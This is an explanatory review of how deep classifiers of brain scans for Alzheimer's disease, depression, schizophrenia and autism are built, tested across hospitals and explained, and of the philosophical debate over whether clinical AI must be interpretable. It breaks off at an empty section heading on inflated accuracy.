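# Explaining deep classifiers of brain scans in neurology and psychiatry

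## Brain scans, deep classifiers and the meaning of "black box"

A deep classifier of brain scans is a computer program that takes an image of a person's brain and returns a probability for each of several diagnoses, such as Alzheimer's disease or no dementia. It uses a deep neural network, a long chain of simple calculations whose numerical settings a computer adjusts step by step on scans that already carry a diagnosis. Researchers have trained such networks on neurological diseases, including Alzheimer's disease, Parkinson's disease and multiple sclerosis, and on psychiatric conditions such as schizophrenia, autism and depression. The output does not show what in the scan led to it, and doctors who have to act on a diagnosis usually want an explanation. Research that tries to provide one is called "explainable AI" or "interpretability".

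### What a scan contains

Computed tomography (CT) sends X-rays through the head from many angles, and a computer works out how strongly each point of tissue absorbs them. CT is fast and shows fresh bleeding clearly. Structural magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) uses a strong magnet and radio pulses. Its signal comes mostly from hydrogen in water and fat and fades at different speeds in grey matter, white matter and fluid, which gives a detailed picture of anatomy. Functional MRI (fMRI) uses the same machine but takes a coarser image every second or two to track changes in blood oxygen, an indirect sign of nerve activity. In a resting-state recording, the person simply lies still, and researchers often reduce the result to a table of how closely activity in each pair of brain regions rises and falls together. Positron emission tomography (PET) maps a radioactive tracer, such as one that binds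 to a disease protein.

All of these produce a three-dimensional grid of numbers. Each cell of the grid is called a voxel, the counterpart of a pixel. A structural MRI with one-millimetre voxels may have a grid of 256 × 256 × 176, or about 11.5 million voxels, of which a little over a million lie inside the brain. An fMRI image with three-millimetre voxels has only about 44,000 in the brain, but a ten-minute recording with an image every two seconds contains 300 images, or about 13 million values in the brain.

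Patients are far scarcer. The 2026 review *Artificial intelligence in psychiatry* cites a meta-analysis of 176 studies that classified depression from biological and neuropsychological markers, of which scans were only one kind. The studies had 60,926 participants in total, a mean of about 350 each. In a study of that size, each structural scan contains more than 3,000 brain voxels for every participant in the study. When a data set has more measurements per person than people, a plain weighted sum of the measurements can almost always separate two groups perfectly, even if the diagnoses were assigned at random. This is called overfitting, and it means the model has learned chance patterns in the sample that will not recur in new patients.

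### Training and testing a network

Most classifiers of brain images are convolutional networks, which apply small filters to the scan. A filter might cover a cube of 3 × 3 × 3 voxels and hold 27 numbers, called weights. At each position in the scan, the network multiplies each voxel by the matching weight and adds up the products. This produces a new image that is bright wherever the local pattern resembles the filter. The network then sets negative values to zero and applies another layer of filters to the resulting images. Early layers respond to edges, and later ones to larger and more complex shapes. The last layer combines the results into one score per diagnosis and converts the scores to probabilities. Smucny, Shi and Davidson (2022), in *Deep Learning in Neuroimaging*, point out that using the same weights at every position reduces the number of weights and so limits overfitting.

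The weights start out random. During training, the program runs a scan with a known diagnosis through the network and computes a loss, commonly the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the correct label. A probability of 0.6 gives a loss of 0.51, and 0.9 gives 0.11. Backpropagation then calculates how a small change in each weight would change the loss, and the program shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. After many thousands of these steps, the network fits its training scans well.

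Because networks can overfit, a good fit to the training scans is weak evidence that a classifier will work on new people. Researchers therefore set some people aside for testing and keep all of a person's scans in either the training set or the test set. In cross-validation, they rotate the groups so that each person is tested once. External validation is a harder test that uses patients from another hospital or study. Common measures of performance are sensitivity (the share of patients whom the classifier labels as ill), specificity (the share of healthy people whom it labels as healthy) and the area under the curve, or AUC. The AUC is the probability that the classifier gives a random patient a higher score than a random healthy person, and 0.5 is chance.

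Small test sets make these figures unstable. Huckins and Poldrack (2024), in *Generative dynamical models for classification of rsfMRI data*, tried to distinguish scans of one volunteer taken after food and coffee from scans taken without either. Their baseline, a conventional classifier, reached 71.5 per cent accuracy in cross-validation when they divided the brain into 7 networks and 74.5 per cent when they used 17. On twelve held-out recordings, the 7-network version scored 86.3 per cent and the 17-network version 58.0 per cent. According to *Artificial intelligence in psychiatry*, external validation is rare in studies of psychiatric classification. It also cites a neuroimaging review that found no study that had checked calibration, that is, whether predictions given a probability of 80 per cent are correct 80 per cent of the time.

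It is also unclear how much deep learning improves on simpler models. The same review reports that deep learning beat standard machine learning in 32 of 35 direct comparisons in neuroimaging. A meta-analysis that Smucny and colleagues cite, on autism, attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) and schizophrenia, also found that deep learning did better, but the difference was statistically significant only for autism. Simpler models that are easier to interpret therefore remain competitive for some psychiatric tasks. Even a network that scores well on new patients may have relied on a shortcut, such as a type of scanner that happens to correlate with the diagnosis, rather than on signs of the illness.

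### Two routes to a diagnosis

A convolutional classifier learns p(label | scan), the probability of a diagnosis given the scan. Statisticians call such a model discriminative because it learns only how to tell the classes apart. A generative model describes how the data arise by learning p(scan | label), the probability of the scan given the diagnosis. In Huckins and Poldrack's example, a discriminative model learns to detect whether a recording comes from a person with ADHD, while a generative model learns to simulate recordings from people with ADHD and a second generative model does the same for people without it. To classify a new recording, one checks which of the two generative models was more likely to have produced it.

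Bayes' rule connects the two quantities:

p(label | scan) = p(scan | label) × p(label) / p(scan)

Here p(label) is how common the diagnosis is before anyone looks at the scan, and p(scan) is the sum of p(scan | label) × p(label) over all the labels, which makes the label probabilities add up to one. Suppose a recording is three times as probable under the ADHD model as under the healthy one. In a research sample where half the people have ADHD, the probability that this person has it is 3 × 0.5 / (3 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.5), or 75 per cent. In a population where 5 per cent have it, the same recording gives a probability of 14 per cent. With a generative model, the doctor can see the base rate and change it. In a discriminative network, the weights come to reflect the proportions of the training sample, so its probabilities of ADHD will be too high in a clinic where a smaller share of people have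 it, unless someone corrects them.

Bayes' rule can also be used to infer the likely values of a generative model's parameters θ, such as the strength of the connection between two brain regions, from one person's data. *Computational Phenotyping in Psychiatry* calls this inverting the model. A hybrid model uses these fitted parameters, instead of the raw scan, as input to a discriminative classifier. This can make the classifier easier to explain because a parameter can have a biological meaning, which a voxel's brightness or a filter weight often lacks. But it has that meaning only if the model describes the brain reasonably well, and Huckins and Poldrack add that a generative model isn't necessarily interpretable. A model that produces realistic images may itself be a deep network with millions of weights.

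### Why the network is opaque, and kinds of explanation

Anyone who has the file for a "black box" network can print every weight and, given enough time, recompute the output for any scan by hand. But they cannot read off from the weights that, say, a small hippocampus (a structure important for memory) tipped the result towards Alzheimer's disease. In a linear model with hippocampal volume as an input, one weight gives the change in the score for each millilitre lost, with the other inputs held fixed. In a deep network, the effect of any weight depends on thousands of others and on the scan, because the rule that sets negative values to zero switches off different parts of the calculation for different patients. Thibeau-Sutre, Collin and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability of Machine Learning Methods Applied to Neuroimaging*, give the example of AlexNet, a well-known network for photographs.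 Its designers displayed only the 96 first-layer filters, which form recognisable pictures of edges and colours, because the weights of deeper layers are misleading when viewed alone.

*Deep learning interpretability in neuroimaging* (Rahman, Calhoun and Plis, 2026) adopts a more detailed account of transparency from the computer scientist Zachary Lipton. A model is simulatable if a person can work through the whole computation in reasonable time, and decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning. It is algorithmically transparent if training on the same data always produces the same best solution. Logistic regression meets this last condition, but a deep network trained twice on the same data can end up with quite different weights. Even a linear model fails the first two conditions if it has a great many inputs or inputs that nobody can interpret.

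A doctor also learns less about the disease from a transparent classifier than one might expect. Thibeau-Sutre and colleagues note that a classifier may need only the medial temporal lobe, which contains the hippocampus, to recognise Alzheimer's disease. Other regions may be diseased too, even though they added nothing to its accuracy.

A local explanation covers one output, such as why the network labelled a particular woman's scan as Alzheimer's disease. A global explanation covers the model's behaviour across all patients. A researcher can get one by shuffling the hippocampal volumes among the participants and measuring how much accuracy falls. *Applications of interpretable deep learning in neuroimaging* (Munroe, da Silva and colleagues, 2024) lists this technique as permutation feature importance.

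Explanations also differ in origin. Researchers compute post hoc explanations after training, for networks that were not designed to be understood. The result is usually a heatmap (also called an attribution or saliency map), which scores each point of the scan for its contribution to the output. It can also be a counterfactual image, an altered version of the patient's scan that the classifier would label differently. Built-in explanations, often called intrinsic, come from components that the designers put into the network before training, such as an attention layer, which learns how much weight to give each region. A network with such a component is still harder to follow than a short decision tree, and Rahman and colleagues insist that its explanations need validation like any others.

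Validating an explanation can mean checking its faithfulness, which is how well it matches what the classifier used, or its plausibility, which is how well it matches what experts expect. These two standards are easily confused. A heatmap that highlights the hippocampus is plausible for Alzheimer's disease even if the classifier's output didn't depend on the hippocampus.

### How doctors reach a diagnosis now

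In much of neurology, the scan itself shows evidence of disease. A radiologist can point to the bleeding in a stroke, a tumour, or the lesions of multiple sclerosis, and software can measure how much a brain region has shrunk. If a heatmap marks part of the scan, a neurologist can look there for such signs.

The diagnosis of Alzheimer's disease has shifted from symptoms to biology. *Circulating Biomarkers for the Early Diagnosis of Alzheimer's Disease* recounts that the 1984 criteria required no biological marker, and that the disease could be confirmed only at autopsy, by finding amyloid plaques and tangles of the protein tau. Research criteria added markers in 2007, including shrinkage on MRI. According to *The 2024 NIA-AA biological definition of Alzheimer's disease*, one positive core test is now enough: an amyloid PET scan, certain measures in spinal fluid, or an accurate blood test,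 such as the one for the tau fragment p-tau217. Structural MRI is not a core test, and *Physical activity in preclinical Alzheimer disease* stresses that it cannot replace one. This is an advantage for a classifier that uses structural MRI, because researchers can check its labels against a measurement that does not depend on the MRI.

Experts still disagree about the boundary between risk and illness. The International Working Group, a body of dementia specialists, considers most people with a positive test and normal cognition to be at risk rather than ill. Other neurological diagnoses also rely heavily on examination. *Pursuit of biomarkers of brain diseases* gives the example of Parkinson's disease, which doctors assess with a standard rating scale, and notes that brain markers have not replaced behavioural ones despite years of research.

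Psychiatrists have no such test. They interview the patient and compare the symptoms with written criteria, which in the United States come from the Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders (DSM). They use scans mainly to rule out a tumour or another physical cause. Aftab reports in Psychiatric Times' *The Future DSM* (2026) that a subcommittee of the American Psychiatric Association concluded that no biomarker has been specific and sensitive enough for routine psychiatric diagnosis, with the recent exception of Alzheimer's disease. The association's plan for the next edition, set out in *APA Releases Roadmap for the Future of the DSM* (2026), includes a process for adding biological factors as evidence emerges.

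The cut-offs have no biological basis either. A diagnosis of major depression requires five of nine listed symptoms. Aftab recalls that Robert Spitzer, who led the 1980 revision of the manual, explained the number by saying that four had seemed too few and six too many. Most patients have a mixture of problems rather than the textbook form of one disorder. When a research consortium sorted people with psychosis by brain recordings, imaging, eye movements and cognitive tests, it arrived at three groups that cut across the traditional diagnoses.

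A psychiatric classifier learns from diagnoses that clinicians made by interview. If it is 80 per cent accurate, it agrees with the interviewers for 80 per cent of people, and no blood test or autopsy can show who was right about the rest. Researchers have no such test for its explanations either. They can compare a heatmap for depression with average differences between groups in earlier studies, but those averages may not apply to an individual patient.

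### What researchers have used so far

The survey by Rahman and colleagues is the broadest count of explanation methods in this field. It covers about 409 neuroimaging studies from 2017 to 2025, including some that used electroencephalography (EEG), which records electrical activity at the scalp. The table gives the number of publications for each of the seven most common post hoc methods. Some studies used several methods and are counted more than once.

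| Method | Basis of the score | Publications |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | Gradients at a late layer of the network | 160 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) | Output score passed back layer by layer under fixed rules | 58 |
| SHAP | Average contribution of a feature across combinations of the others | 52 |
| Occlusion | Change in output after covering part of the scan | 50 |
| Guided backpropagation | Gradients passed back without their negative values | 39 |
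| Integrated gradients | Gradients averaged on a path from a baseline image to the scan | 35 |
| LIME | Weights of a simple model that imitates the network near one scan | 21 |

Grad-CAM's lead in popularity is not evidence of its quality. Rahman and colleagues found that researchers mostly chose their method by habit or rule of thumb, and attributed the popularity of post hoc methods to free software that works on almost any network without special preparation. Munroe and colleagues, who reviewed 75 peer-reviewed studies, excluding EEG, also concluded that the most popular methods may be a poor fit for brain images.

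Alzheimer's disease is the most studied condition in the larger survey, and MRI is the most common type of scan. The survey also includes studies of schizophrenia, autism and depression. Experience with these methods therefore comes disproportionately from a disease for which explanations can be checked against independent evidence, but researchers have seldom made such checks. In most studies they judged the heatmaps by intuition or earlier findings, which tests only whether the maps are plausible. Rahman and colleagues found only one study, on Alzheimer's disease, that compared the network's maps with brain tissue after death and its diagnoses with those of practising neurologists.

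## Arguments about what a clinical explanation must provide

A doctor who asks for an explanation of a classifier's output may want one of several things. Suppose a network in a memory clinic gives a 72-year-old man an 80 per cent probability of Alzheimer's disease. His neurologist could ask four questions:

- Is this output reliable for this patient?
- What in the scan produced it?
- What would have changed it?
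- What process in his brain is causing the illness, and could a treatment alter it?

A classifier's test results on similar patients help show whether its output for a particular patient is reliable. Learning what produced that output requires finding out which features of the scan the network used, and learning what would have changed it requires running altered scans through the network. These are all questions about the classifier. What caused the illness is a separate question about the patient, who would be just as ill without the scan.

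### Two meanings of interpretability

*Advancing brain network models to reconcile functional neuroimaging and clinical research* (Kobeleva, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes two senses in which researchers call a model "interpretable". The first concerns the classifier: researchers can identify the features it relies on, which helps them detect hidden biases and helps clinicians allow for possible errors when they choose a treatment. The second concerns the illness, and requires the model's parameters to stand for biological mechanisms, such as the concentration of a chemical messenger that PET can measure. Drug developers need the second kind of interpretability because a drug has to act on a mechanism in the brain.

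Kobeleva and colleagues give an example from stroke. Activity in the motor cortex of the damaged hemisphere, recorded with fMRI in the first week, helps to predict which patients will recover movement well. But this doesn't show whether stimulating the motor cortex would improve recovery or whether low activity there is just a sign of a larger stroke. To investigate this, they propose fitting a biophysical model, a set of equations for how brain regions drive one another's activity, to each patient's recording. Researchers could then simulate a treatment in the model. They could also use the fitted parameters as inputs to a classifier, an approach known as generative embedding.

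### Explanation and intervention

In *Making Things Happen* (2003), the philosopher James Woodward gave a more exact account of explanation. On this account, called interventionism, X explains Y if an intervention on X would change Y or the probability of Y. The intervention must set X independently of X's usual causes, affect Y only through X, and be uncorrelated with other causes of Y. A randomised drug trial comes close to meeting these conditions. A coin toss decides who takes the drug, so sicker patients are no more likely to get it, and a placebo keeps patients' expectations the same in both groups.

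Statisticians write P(Y | X = x) for the probability of Y among people in whom X happens to equal x, and P(Y | do(X = x)) for its probability if someone sets X to x. The two can differ greatly. In Alzheimer's disease, the ventricles (fluid-filled spaces inside the brain) widen because the tissue around them shrinks. Dementia is therefore more common among people with wide ventricles, and a network may learn to use ventricle size. Suppose a researcher edits the 72-year-old's scan so that his ventricles look normal, and the network's probability falls from 80 to 35 per cent. Ventricle size then helps to explain the output but not the dementia, since draining the fluid would not bring back the lost nerve cells.

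Wide ventricles have a different role in normal pressure hydrocephalus, another illness of older people. Surgeons treat it by draining fluid through a tube called a shunt, and many patients walk better afterwards. A heatmap could highlight the ventricles in both illnesses without showing that draining them helps in only one.

The psychiatrist Kenneth Kendler and the philosopher John Campbell applied interventionism to psychiatry in 2009. The approach suits psychiatry because it separates causes from mere predictors and does not require a cause to be biological. A humiliating divorce can cause depression in the same sense as a hormone can, provided that preventing the divorce would have lowered the risk. A classifier that receives only a scan cannot identify the divorce, even if its output depends on traces the divorce left in the brain. On this view, doctors can also know that a treatment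 works without knowing how, as with lithium, which stabilises mood in bipolar disorder by a mechanism that is still uncertain.

### Whether proven accuracy is enough

The philosopher Alex John London argues that doctors can rely on a classifier without knowing how it works, just as they rely on lithium. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2023) set out and then criticise this view in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*. London points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone knew why it relieved pain, and that plausible theories have done harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing more tissue would stop breast cancer from returning, until trials refuted the idea. London argues that where causal knowledge is this incomplete, careful testing matters more than explanation, and a blanket preference for simpler but less accurate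 models is a "lethal prejudice". In *Artificial intelligence and patient-centered decision making*, Bjerring and Busch argue that if AI systems surpassed doctors in accuracy, reliability and knowledge, doctors would have a prima facie obligation (one that holds unless something outweighs it) to bring their verdicts into line with the systems'.

Hatherley and colleagues reply that an accurate diagnosis does not help a patient by itself. The benefit depends on what doctors and patients do with it, and a less accurate system that doctors understand and use may do more good than a more accurate one that they ignore. This is a strong objection to relying on accuracy alone, but it has less force against London's full proposal, which also calls for trials that compare a system with usual care and measure outcomes that matter to patients. Such trials would show the effects of doctors ignoring or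 misusing the system. The comparison with lithium also supports requiring them, because trials of lithium measured whether patients did better, whereas a classifier's accuracy measures only how often it agrees with a label.

A network that predicted deaths from pneumonia shows what can go wrong when accuracy is the only test. It rated people with asthma as less likely to die than other patients. The pattern was real, because hospitals sent people with asthma straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment saved many of them. The computer scientist Rich Caruana and colleagues therefore preferred a less accurate but more transparent model in which they could correct the weight for asthma. London answers that the network was right about who dies under standard care, and that the mistake would be to use it to decide who needs care. This is correct, but someone first has to notice the difference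 between those two uses. Anyone who read the transparent model could see the pattern, whereas in a test on further records from the same hospitals it would have improved the network's score.

Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, argue that testing and explanation are compatible. They would make thorough testing the default and discuss the need for an explanation separately for each use. Trials are slow and expensive and often fail, so developers could save effort by first discarding models whose explanations make no clinical sense. They also question the analogy between models and drugs, noting that hospitals let only trained specialists operate X-ray machines because someone has to recognise and control the ways the equipment can fail.

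The argument from accuracy is easier to apply in neurology, where researchers can often check a diagnosis against biology, than in psychiatry, where they have only the interview. Kobeleva and colleagues think classifiers can tolerate imperfect labels. With enough patients and repeated assessments, a classifier can become more accurate than the labels it learned from, provided the errors are random. If interviewers tend to miss depression in older men, the classifier will learn to miss it too, and repeating the interviews will not help. Trials of whether patients get better are therefore even more important for psychiatric classifiers than for neurological ones.

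### What an explanation adds for one patient

Even a well-tested classifier can be unreliable for a particular person. Suppose it is right for 90 per cent of the 1,000 patients in a trial. It could have been right for 94 per cent of the 900 who had never had a stroke, but only 54 per cent of the 100 who had. For a neurologist whose patient has had a stroke, the relevant figure is 54 per cent. Researchers can report results for such groups separately, but patients differ in more ways than any trial can cover. Where no such results exist, an explanation might show that the classifier has gone wrong for a particular patient.

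Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, argue that present methods are unlikely to explain decisions about individual patients adequately. They caution against requiring explainability in medical AI and favour rigorous testing on many different populations. Cinà and colleagues, who disagree with them on much else, acknowledge that a user often cannot tell whether an explanation is sensible for the individual patient and falls back on intuition. If a heatmap highlights a kidney, the doctor sees a kidney, but the network may have responded to something else in the same place. On a brain scan, a bright patch over the hippocampus could reflect its volume, its brightness or a blur caused by head movement.

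Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, compares two heatmaps for a photograph of a dog. The one for the label "Siberian husky" looked essentially the same as the one for "transverse flute". Each showed which parts of the image the network used, but not how it used them. Rudin adds that researchers often display a heatmap only for the correct label, which hides the problem. A neurologist who sees a convincing map for Alzheimer's disease should therefore also ask for the map for frontotemporal dementia, which also shrinks the brain.

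Hatherley and colleagues distinguish an explanation, which is an account of why a system reached a judgement, from a justification, which is an account of why the judgement is a good one. If a doctor disagrees with a cancer classifier, learning which parts of the image influenced it gives the doctor little reason to defer to it, even if those parts look relevant. Similarly, "The network relied on the hippocampus" explains a diagnosis, while "His hippocampus is smaller than in 95 per cent of men his age" begins to justify it, and a neurologist can check that claim with a measurement. Doctors may also mistake an explanation of the output for a cause of the illness. *To explain or not to explain?* (2022) warns that explanations of clinical AI rest on correlations, which may be accidental, and that clinicians might wrongly assume causality.

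These doubts also affect policy. Many of the AI-based devices that the US Food and Drug Administration has approved use black-box models. Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2021) point out in *Beware explanations from AI in health care* that requiring explanations for such devices means, in practice, requiring post hoc ones, and they advise against such a requirement. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* (2026) still lists instability, limited fidelity to the model and too little clinical validation among the failings of post hoc methods, though its evidence comes from tumours rather than brain disorders.

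Cinà and colleagues largely concede the point for images, because a single pixel has no meaning of its own. They defend explanations of single outputs for data such as health records. A doctor who learns that a risk score depended on blood glucose can judge whether that makes sense for the patient. On this view, a brain classifier would be easier to check if its inputs were named measurements instead of voxels. They also argue that doctors who check individual outputs may notice errors that, taken together, reveal a general fault. *Healthcare AI, explainability, and the human-machine relationship* (2025) similarly aims to let physicians reconstruct the factors crucial to an output so that they can evaluate it. A heatmap of a brain scan may be more useful for rejecting bad outputs than for confirming good ones. If the map is faithful and the brightest area lies outside the skull, the neurologist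 has a clear reason to reject the output, while a bright hippocampus is only weak evidence that the output is right.

### Models that are interpretable by design

Rudin argues against using black boxes for high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model does as well. An interpretable model has a restricted form that makes it useful to people or consistent with what they know about the subject. It might be a short list of rules, or a score that can only rise as a certain risk factor rises. People can read the reasons for an output from the model itself.

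Rudin argues that a separate explanation of a black box can never be completely faithful, because one that matched the original everywhere could replace it. Close agreement between their outputs also does not show that the two work in the same way. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a linear model that included race to the outputs of COMPAS, a proprietary program that American courts use to predict reoffending, and concluded that COMPAS was racially biased. But the program may have depended on race only through the correlation of race with age and criminal history. Similarly, a simple model meant to explain an Alzheimer's network might imitate its outputs by using the ventricles when the network used the hippocampus, since both change as the disease advances.

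This argument applies most directly to methods such as LIME, which approximate the network with a second model. Other explanations are incomplete but not false. If blanking out the hippocampus lowers the network's output probability from 80 to 50 per cent, a report of that drop is true of the network, even though it leaves out most of the calculation.

Rudin also rejects the common belief that interpretable models must be less accurate. In a project on power failures in New York, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1 per cent, and the team gained more by interpreting the results and correcting the data. On records from a Florida county, three rules about age, sex and past offences predicted rearrest about as well as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. But both examples used data in which each entry already had a meaning. Rudin accepts that deep learning is much more accurate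 than older methods on images and that interpretability is harder to define there. Designers can still build in some forms of it. For example, in 2021 Alina Jade Barnett and colleagues made a network for mammograms that compares parts of a new image with parts of earlier cases.

Rudin's claim holds for brain scans only if researchers can replace the voxels with meaningful measurements without losing the information that matters. Neurologists already know many of the measurements they would want, such as the volume of the hippocampus or the number of lesions, but psychiatrists do not. Deep learning has outperformed standard machine learning in most neuroimaging comparisons, which suggests that simpler models lose useful information, but the extra accuracy could also have come from shortcuts. One of Rudin's policy proposals would produce better evidence by requiring any organisation that introduces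 a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task.

Readable models also help when a doctor knows something that the model may not. COMPAS ignores the seriousness of the current crime, and Rudin suspects that many judges are unaware of this. With a brain scan, a doctor needs to know what the network used to avoid counting the same evidence twice. Suppose a network's output amounts to odds of 3 to 1 in favour of Alzheimer's disease, and the neurologist doubles them because of the patient's age. The odds become 6 to 1, a probability of 86 per cent. But if the network's output already reflected his age, through the general shrinkage of his brain, the odds should have stayed at 3 to 1, or 75 per cent.

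Some defenders of black boxes argue that knowing what would have changed the output is enough. For example, a bank might tell a customer that it would have approved a loan if the customer had owed $1,000 less. Rudin objects that the smallest change may differ from person to person and is calculated without facts outside the database. With brain scans, the smallest edit that reverses a diagnosis may also not correspond to any change a living brain could undergo.

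### Understanding in psychiatry

Psychiatrists have additional reasons to want a model they can follow. In *Illuminating the Black Box*, Sheu (2020) mentions trust, the search for biological mechanisms, legal requirements and the role of values in treatment. One patient may accept weight gain from a drug to avoid drowsiness, while another may prefer the reverse. A psychiatrist who knows how a model reached its recommendation can adjust that recommendation to the patient's wishes. Sheu also notes that a network that relies on peripheral features can classify depression well in the data used to build it but do worse in practice.

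Some researchers in mental health ask for models that are "understandable", meaning that they meet two conditions. First, the inputs and the features the model derives from them should correspond to something clinicians recognise or have a clear clinical meaning. Second, clinicians should be able to follow how the model turns the features into an output, or at least explore how the output changes when they change an input. Logistic regression on age and a memory score meets both conditions. A deep network for obsessive-compulsive disorder could partly meet the first if it began by scoring each brain region's similarity to the same region in patients. The researchers consider understandability especially important in psychiatry because symptoms, diagnoses and possible causes are linked only by probabilities. Abnormal beliefs, for example, occur in psychosis but also in some people with depression.

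Explaining a poor model in familiar terms can make it look sound. A region of a patient's brain may resemble the same region in other patients because they all take the same drug, and a psychiatrist could follow every step of the calculation without discovering this. An understandable explanation is still useful because it provides a specific claim to test, in this case that the region also differs in patients who have never taken the drug. A neurologist can often test such a claim in the individual patient, with a spinal fluid sample or another scan, but a psychiatrist usually has to wait for a group study.

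How patients understand a mental illness shapes how they experience it, and critics of data-driven psychiatry argue that better predictions will not transform treatment unless they improve this understanding. For example, a patient told that a weak connection between two brain regions added 0.2 to his depression score learns little he can use.

### Prediction and understanding

Much of this dispute rests on the assumption that people must give up some understanding to get better predictions. The philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta defends a version of this assumption for neuroscience, arguing that deep networks are accurate but opaque, and that the simple models of the brain people can understand are inaccurate. Crook and Kästner, in *Don't Fear the Bogeyman*, reply that this confuses how easy a model is to understand with how much it helps people understand the brain. In their account, understanding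 something means being able to predict it roughly, answer a range of questions about it, and intervene on it or at least describe how one would.

Crook and Kästner argue that a partial grasp of a good model can provide more understanding than a complete grasp of a poor one. In their example, a behaviour depends on five factors. Bob predicts it by adding up two numbers, which he does perfectly. Alice has a model with five predictors. She multiplies four of them by different weights and always forgets the fifth. She also makes arithmetic mistakes, but her predictions are still better than Bob's.

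The example is less convincing for diagnosis. Crook and Kästner are concerned with networks that scientists build to represent the brain, not with those they use as tools, and a diagnostic classifier is usually a tool. Alice is also better than Bob at only one of the three abilities, prediction. If one of her predictors were ventricle size, she might forecast dementia well without knowing how to prevent it.

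Crook and Kästner accept that a network contributes to understanding only in combination with other evidence. They cite experiments in which networks trained to recognise objects relied more on texture, whereas people rely more on shape, so good performance did not show that the two worked alike. Kozachkov and colleagues trained networks to hold items in memory, some of which had connections whose strength changed briefly during use. Both kinds withstood distraction, but those with changing connections performed better after some connections were removed, and their activity was closer to that of the primate prefrontal cortex. The researchers had altered one component and compared the results with a real brain. A classifier trained on scans and diagnoses does not provide this kind of evidence. To show that a feature it uses is a cause of depression, researchers would have to change that feature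 in patients and see whether the patients recover.

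## Observed failures of diagnostic classifiers across hospitals and disorders

A classifier that has learned signs of an illness should keep most of its accuracy at a hospital that supplied none of its training scans. If accuracy drops sharply, the network probably relied in part on something specific to the training hospitals, such as their scanners or how they recruited patients. The most useful figures therefore come from studies with external validation. Many report balanced accuracy, the mean of sensitivity and specificity, because guessing scores 50 per cent on it whatever the proportion of participants who are ill.

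### Accuracy at new hospitals

Two groups trained networks on structural MRI from the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative (ADNI), a North American study with dozens of sites. Tinauer, Sackl and colleagues tested theirs on 759 Austrian scans (*Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification*, 2025). Brima, Atemkeng and colleagues used 1,703 records from OASIS-3, a study in St Louis whose participants are mostly healthy (*Multimodal Cross-Attention Deep Learning for Explainable Alzheimer's Disease Diagnosis*, 2026).

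In *Classification of major depressive disorder using vertex-wise brain sulcal depth*, Goya-Maldonado, Erwin-Grabner and colleagues (2025) analysed structural MRI from 7,012 people at 31 sites of ENIGMA, an international consortium that pools brain scans. In *Multi‐Site Transfer Classification of Major Depressive Disorder*, Su, Qin and colleagues (2026) analysed functional MRI from 3,335 people at 33 sites. Both groups tested their networks twice, once with people from every site in both the training and test data, and once on sites left out of training.

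| Task | Study | Scan | Test people from training sites | Test people from new sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's or healthy | Tinauer and colleagues | Structural MRI | 82% | 73% |
| Alzheimer's, mild impairment or healthy | Brima and colleagues | Structural MRI | AUC below 0.88 | AUC 0.91 |
| Depressed or healthy | Goya-Maldonado and colleagues | Structural MRI | 58% | 51% |
| Depressed or healthy | Su and colleagues | Functional MRI | 66% | 62% |

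The network unexpectedly did better on the OASIS-3 data from St Louis than on data from its training source, probably because of the mix of participants. Healthy people supplied 1,323 of the OASIS-3 records and people with Alzheimer's disease only 85, so the test contained many easy cases. The network still had difficulty telling healthy people from those with mild impairment, the distinction that matters most for early diagnosis.

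Some results for depression are better than those in the table. *Functional connectivity–based classification and subtyping of major depression for precision mental health* (2026) gives the accuracy for each of 17 sites when the network had trained on the others. Accuracy ranged from 54 to 85 per cent, with a mean of 67. The mean rose to 73 per cent after the researchers applied ComBat, a statistical method that makes sites comparable by shifting and rescaling each site's measurements. But ComBat needs a batch of scans from a new hospital before it can adjust any of them. Su and colleagues also improved their result, to 67 per cent, by training the network further on some people from the target site. Their headline figure of 70 per cent depends on choosing, for each site, the stopping point with the highest validation accuracy, which favours results that were high by chance.

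For schizophrenia, recent performance figures come mostly from tests within a single collection of scans. In *Decision processes in 3D structural MRI schizophrenia classification evaluated with saliency maps* (2026), seven convolutional networks all exceeded 70 per cent on 192 people. *Comparative Evaluation of Resting-State fMRI Representations for Schizophrenia Classification Using Deep Learning* (2026) reports 80 per cent in cross-validation. A third 2026 study, *Machine learning-based morphological brain analysis in schizophrenia and unaffected siblings*, reports 97.9 per cent for its "entire dataset" of more than 1,000 people, compared with 73 or 74 per cent in earlier work it cites. If the entire dataset includes the people used for training, that figure is weak evidence of how well the model would classify new patients. The review *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) in schizophrenia*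 (2026) concludes that models often perform worse on external data.

Most autism research uses the Autism Brain Imaging Data Exchange (ABIDE), a public collection of data from many sites. *Benchmarking Synolitic Graphs for Autism Classification from Multisite Resting-State fMRI* (2026) gives the typical accuracy as 67 to 70 per cent, while *Multi-Site Classification of Autism Spectrum Disorder Using Spatially Constrained ICA* (2026) lists results from 59 to 83 per cent. Such figures are hard to compare because experimental set-ups differ, as Dong, Batalle and Deprez note in *A Framework for Comparison and Interpretation of Machine Learning Classifiers* (2025). A result on ABIDE also does not show how a classifier would perform at a new hospital, unless the researchers tested it on whole sites excluded from training.

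To compare the Alzheimer's and depression results roughly on one scale, suppose that a classifier's scores for patients and healthy people follow two bell curves of equal width, with the cut-off midway between them. An accuracy of 73 per cent, as in Austria, then means that the two averages are 1.2 standard deviations apart. At 62 per cent they are 0.6 apart, and at 51 per cent only 0.05, so the curves almost coincide. The same kind of network reached 87 per cent when Su and colleagues trained it to tell men from women in 8,474 healthy people, so the difference isn't simply due to poor scanners or weak networks.

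### How accuracy becomes inflated

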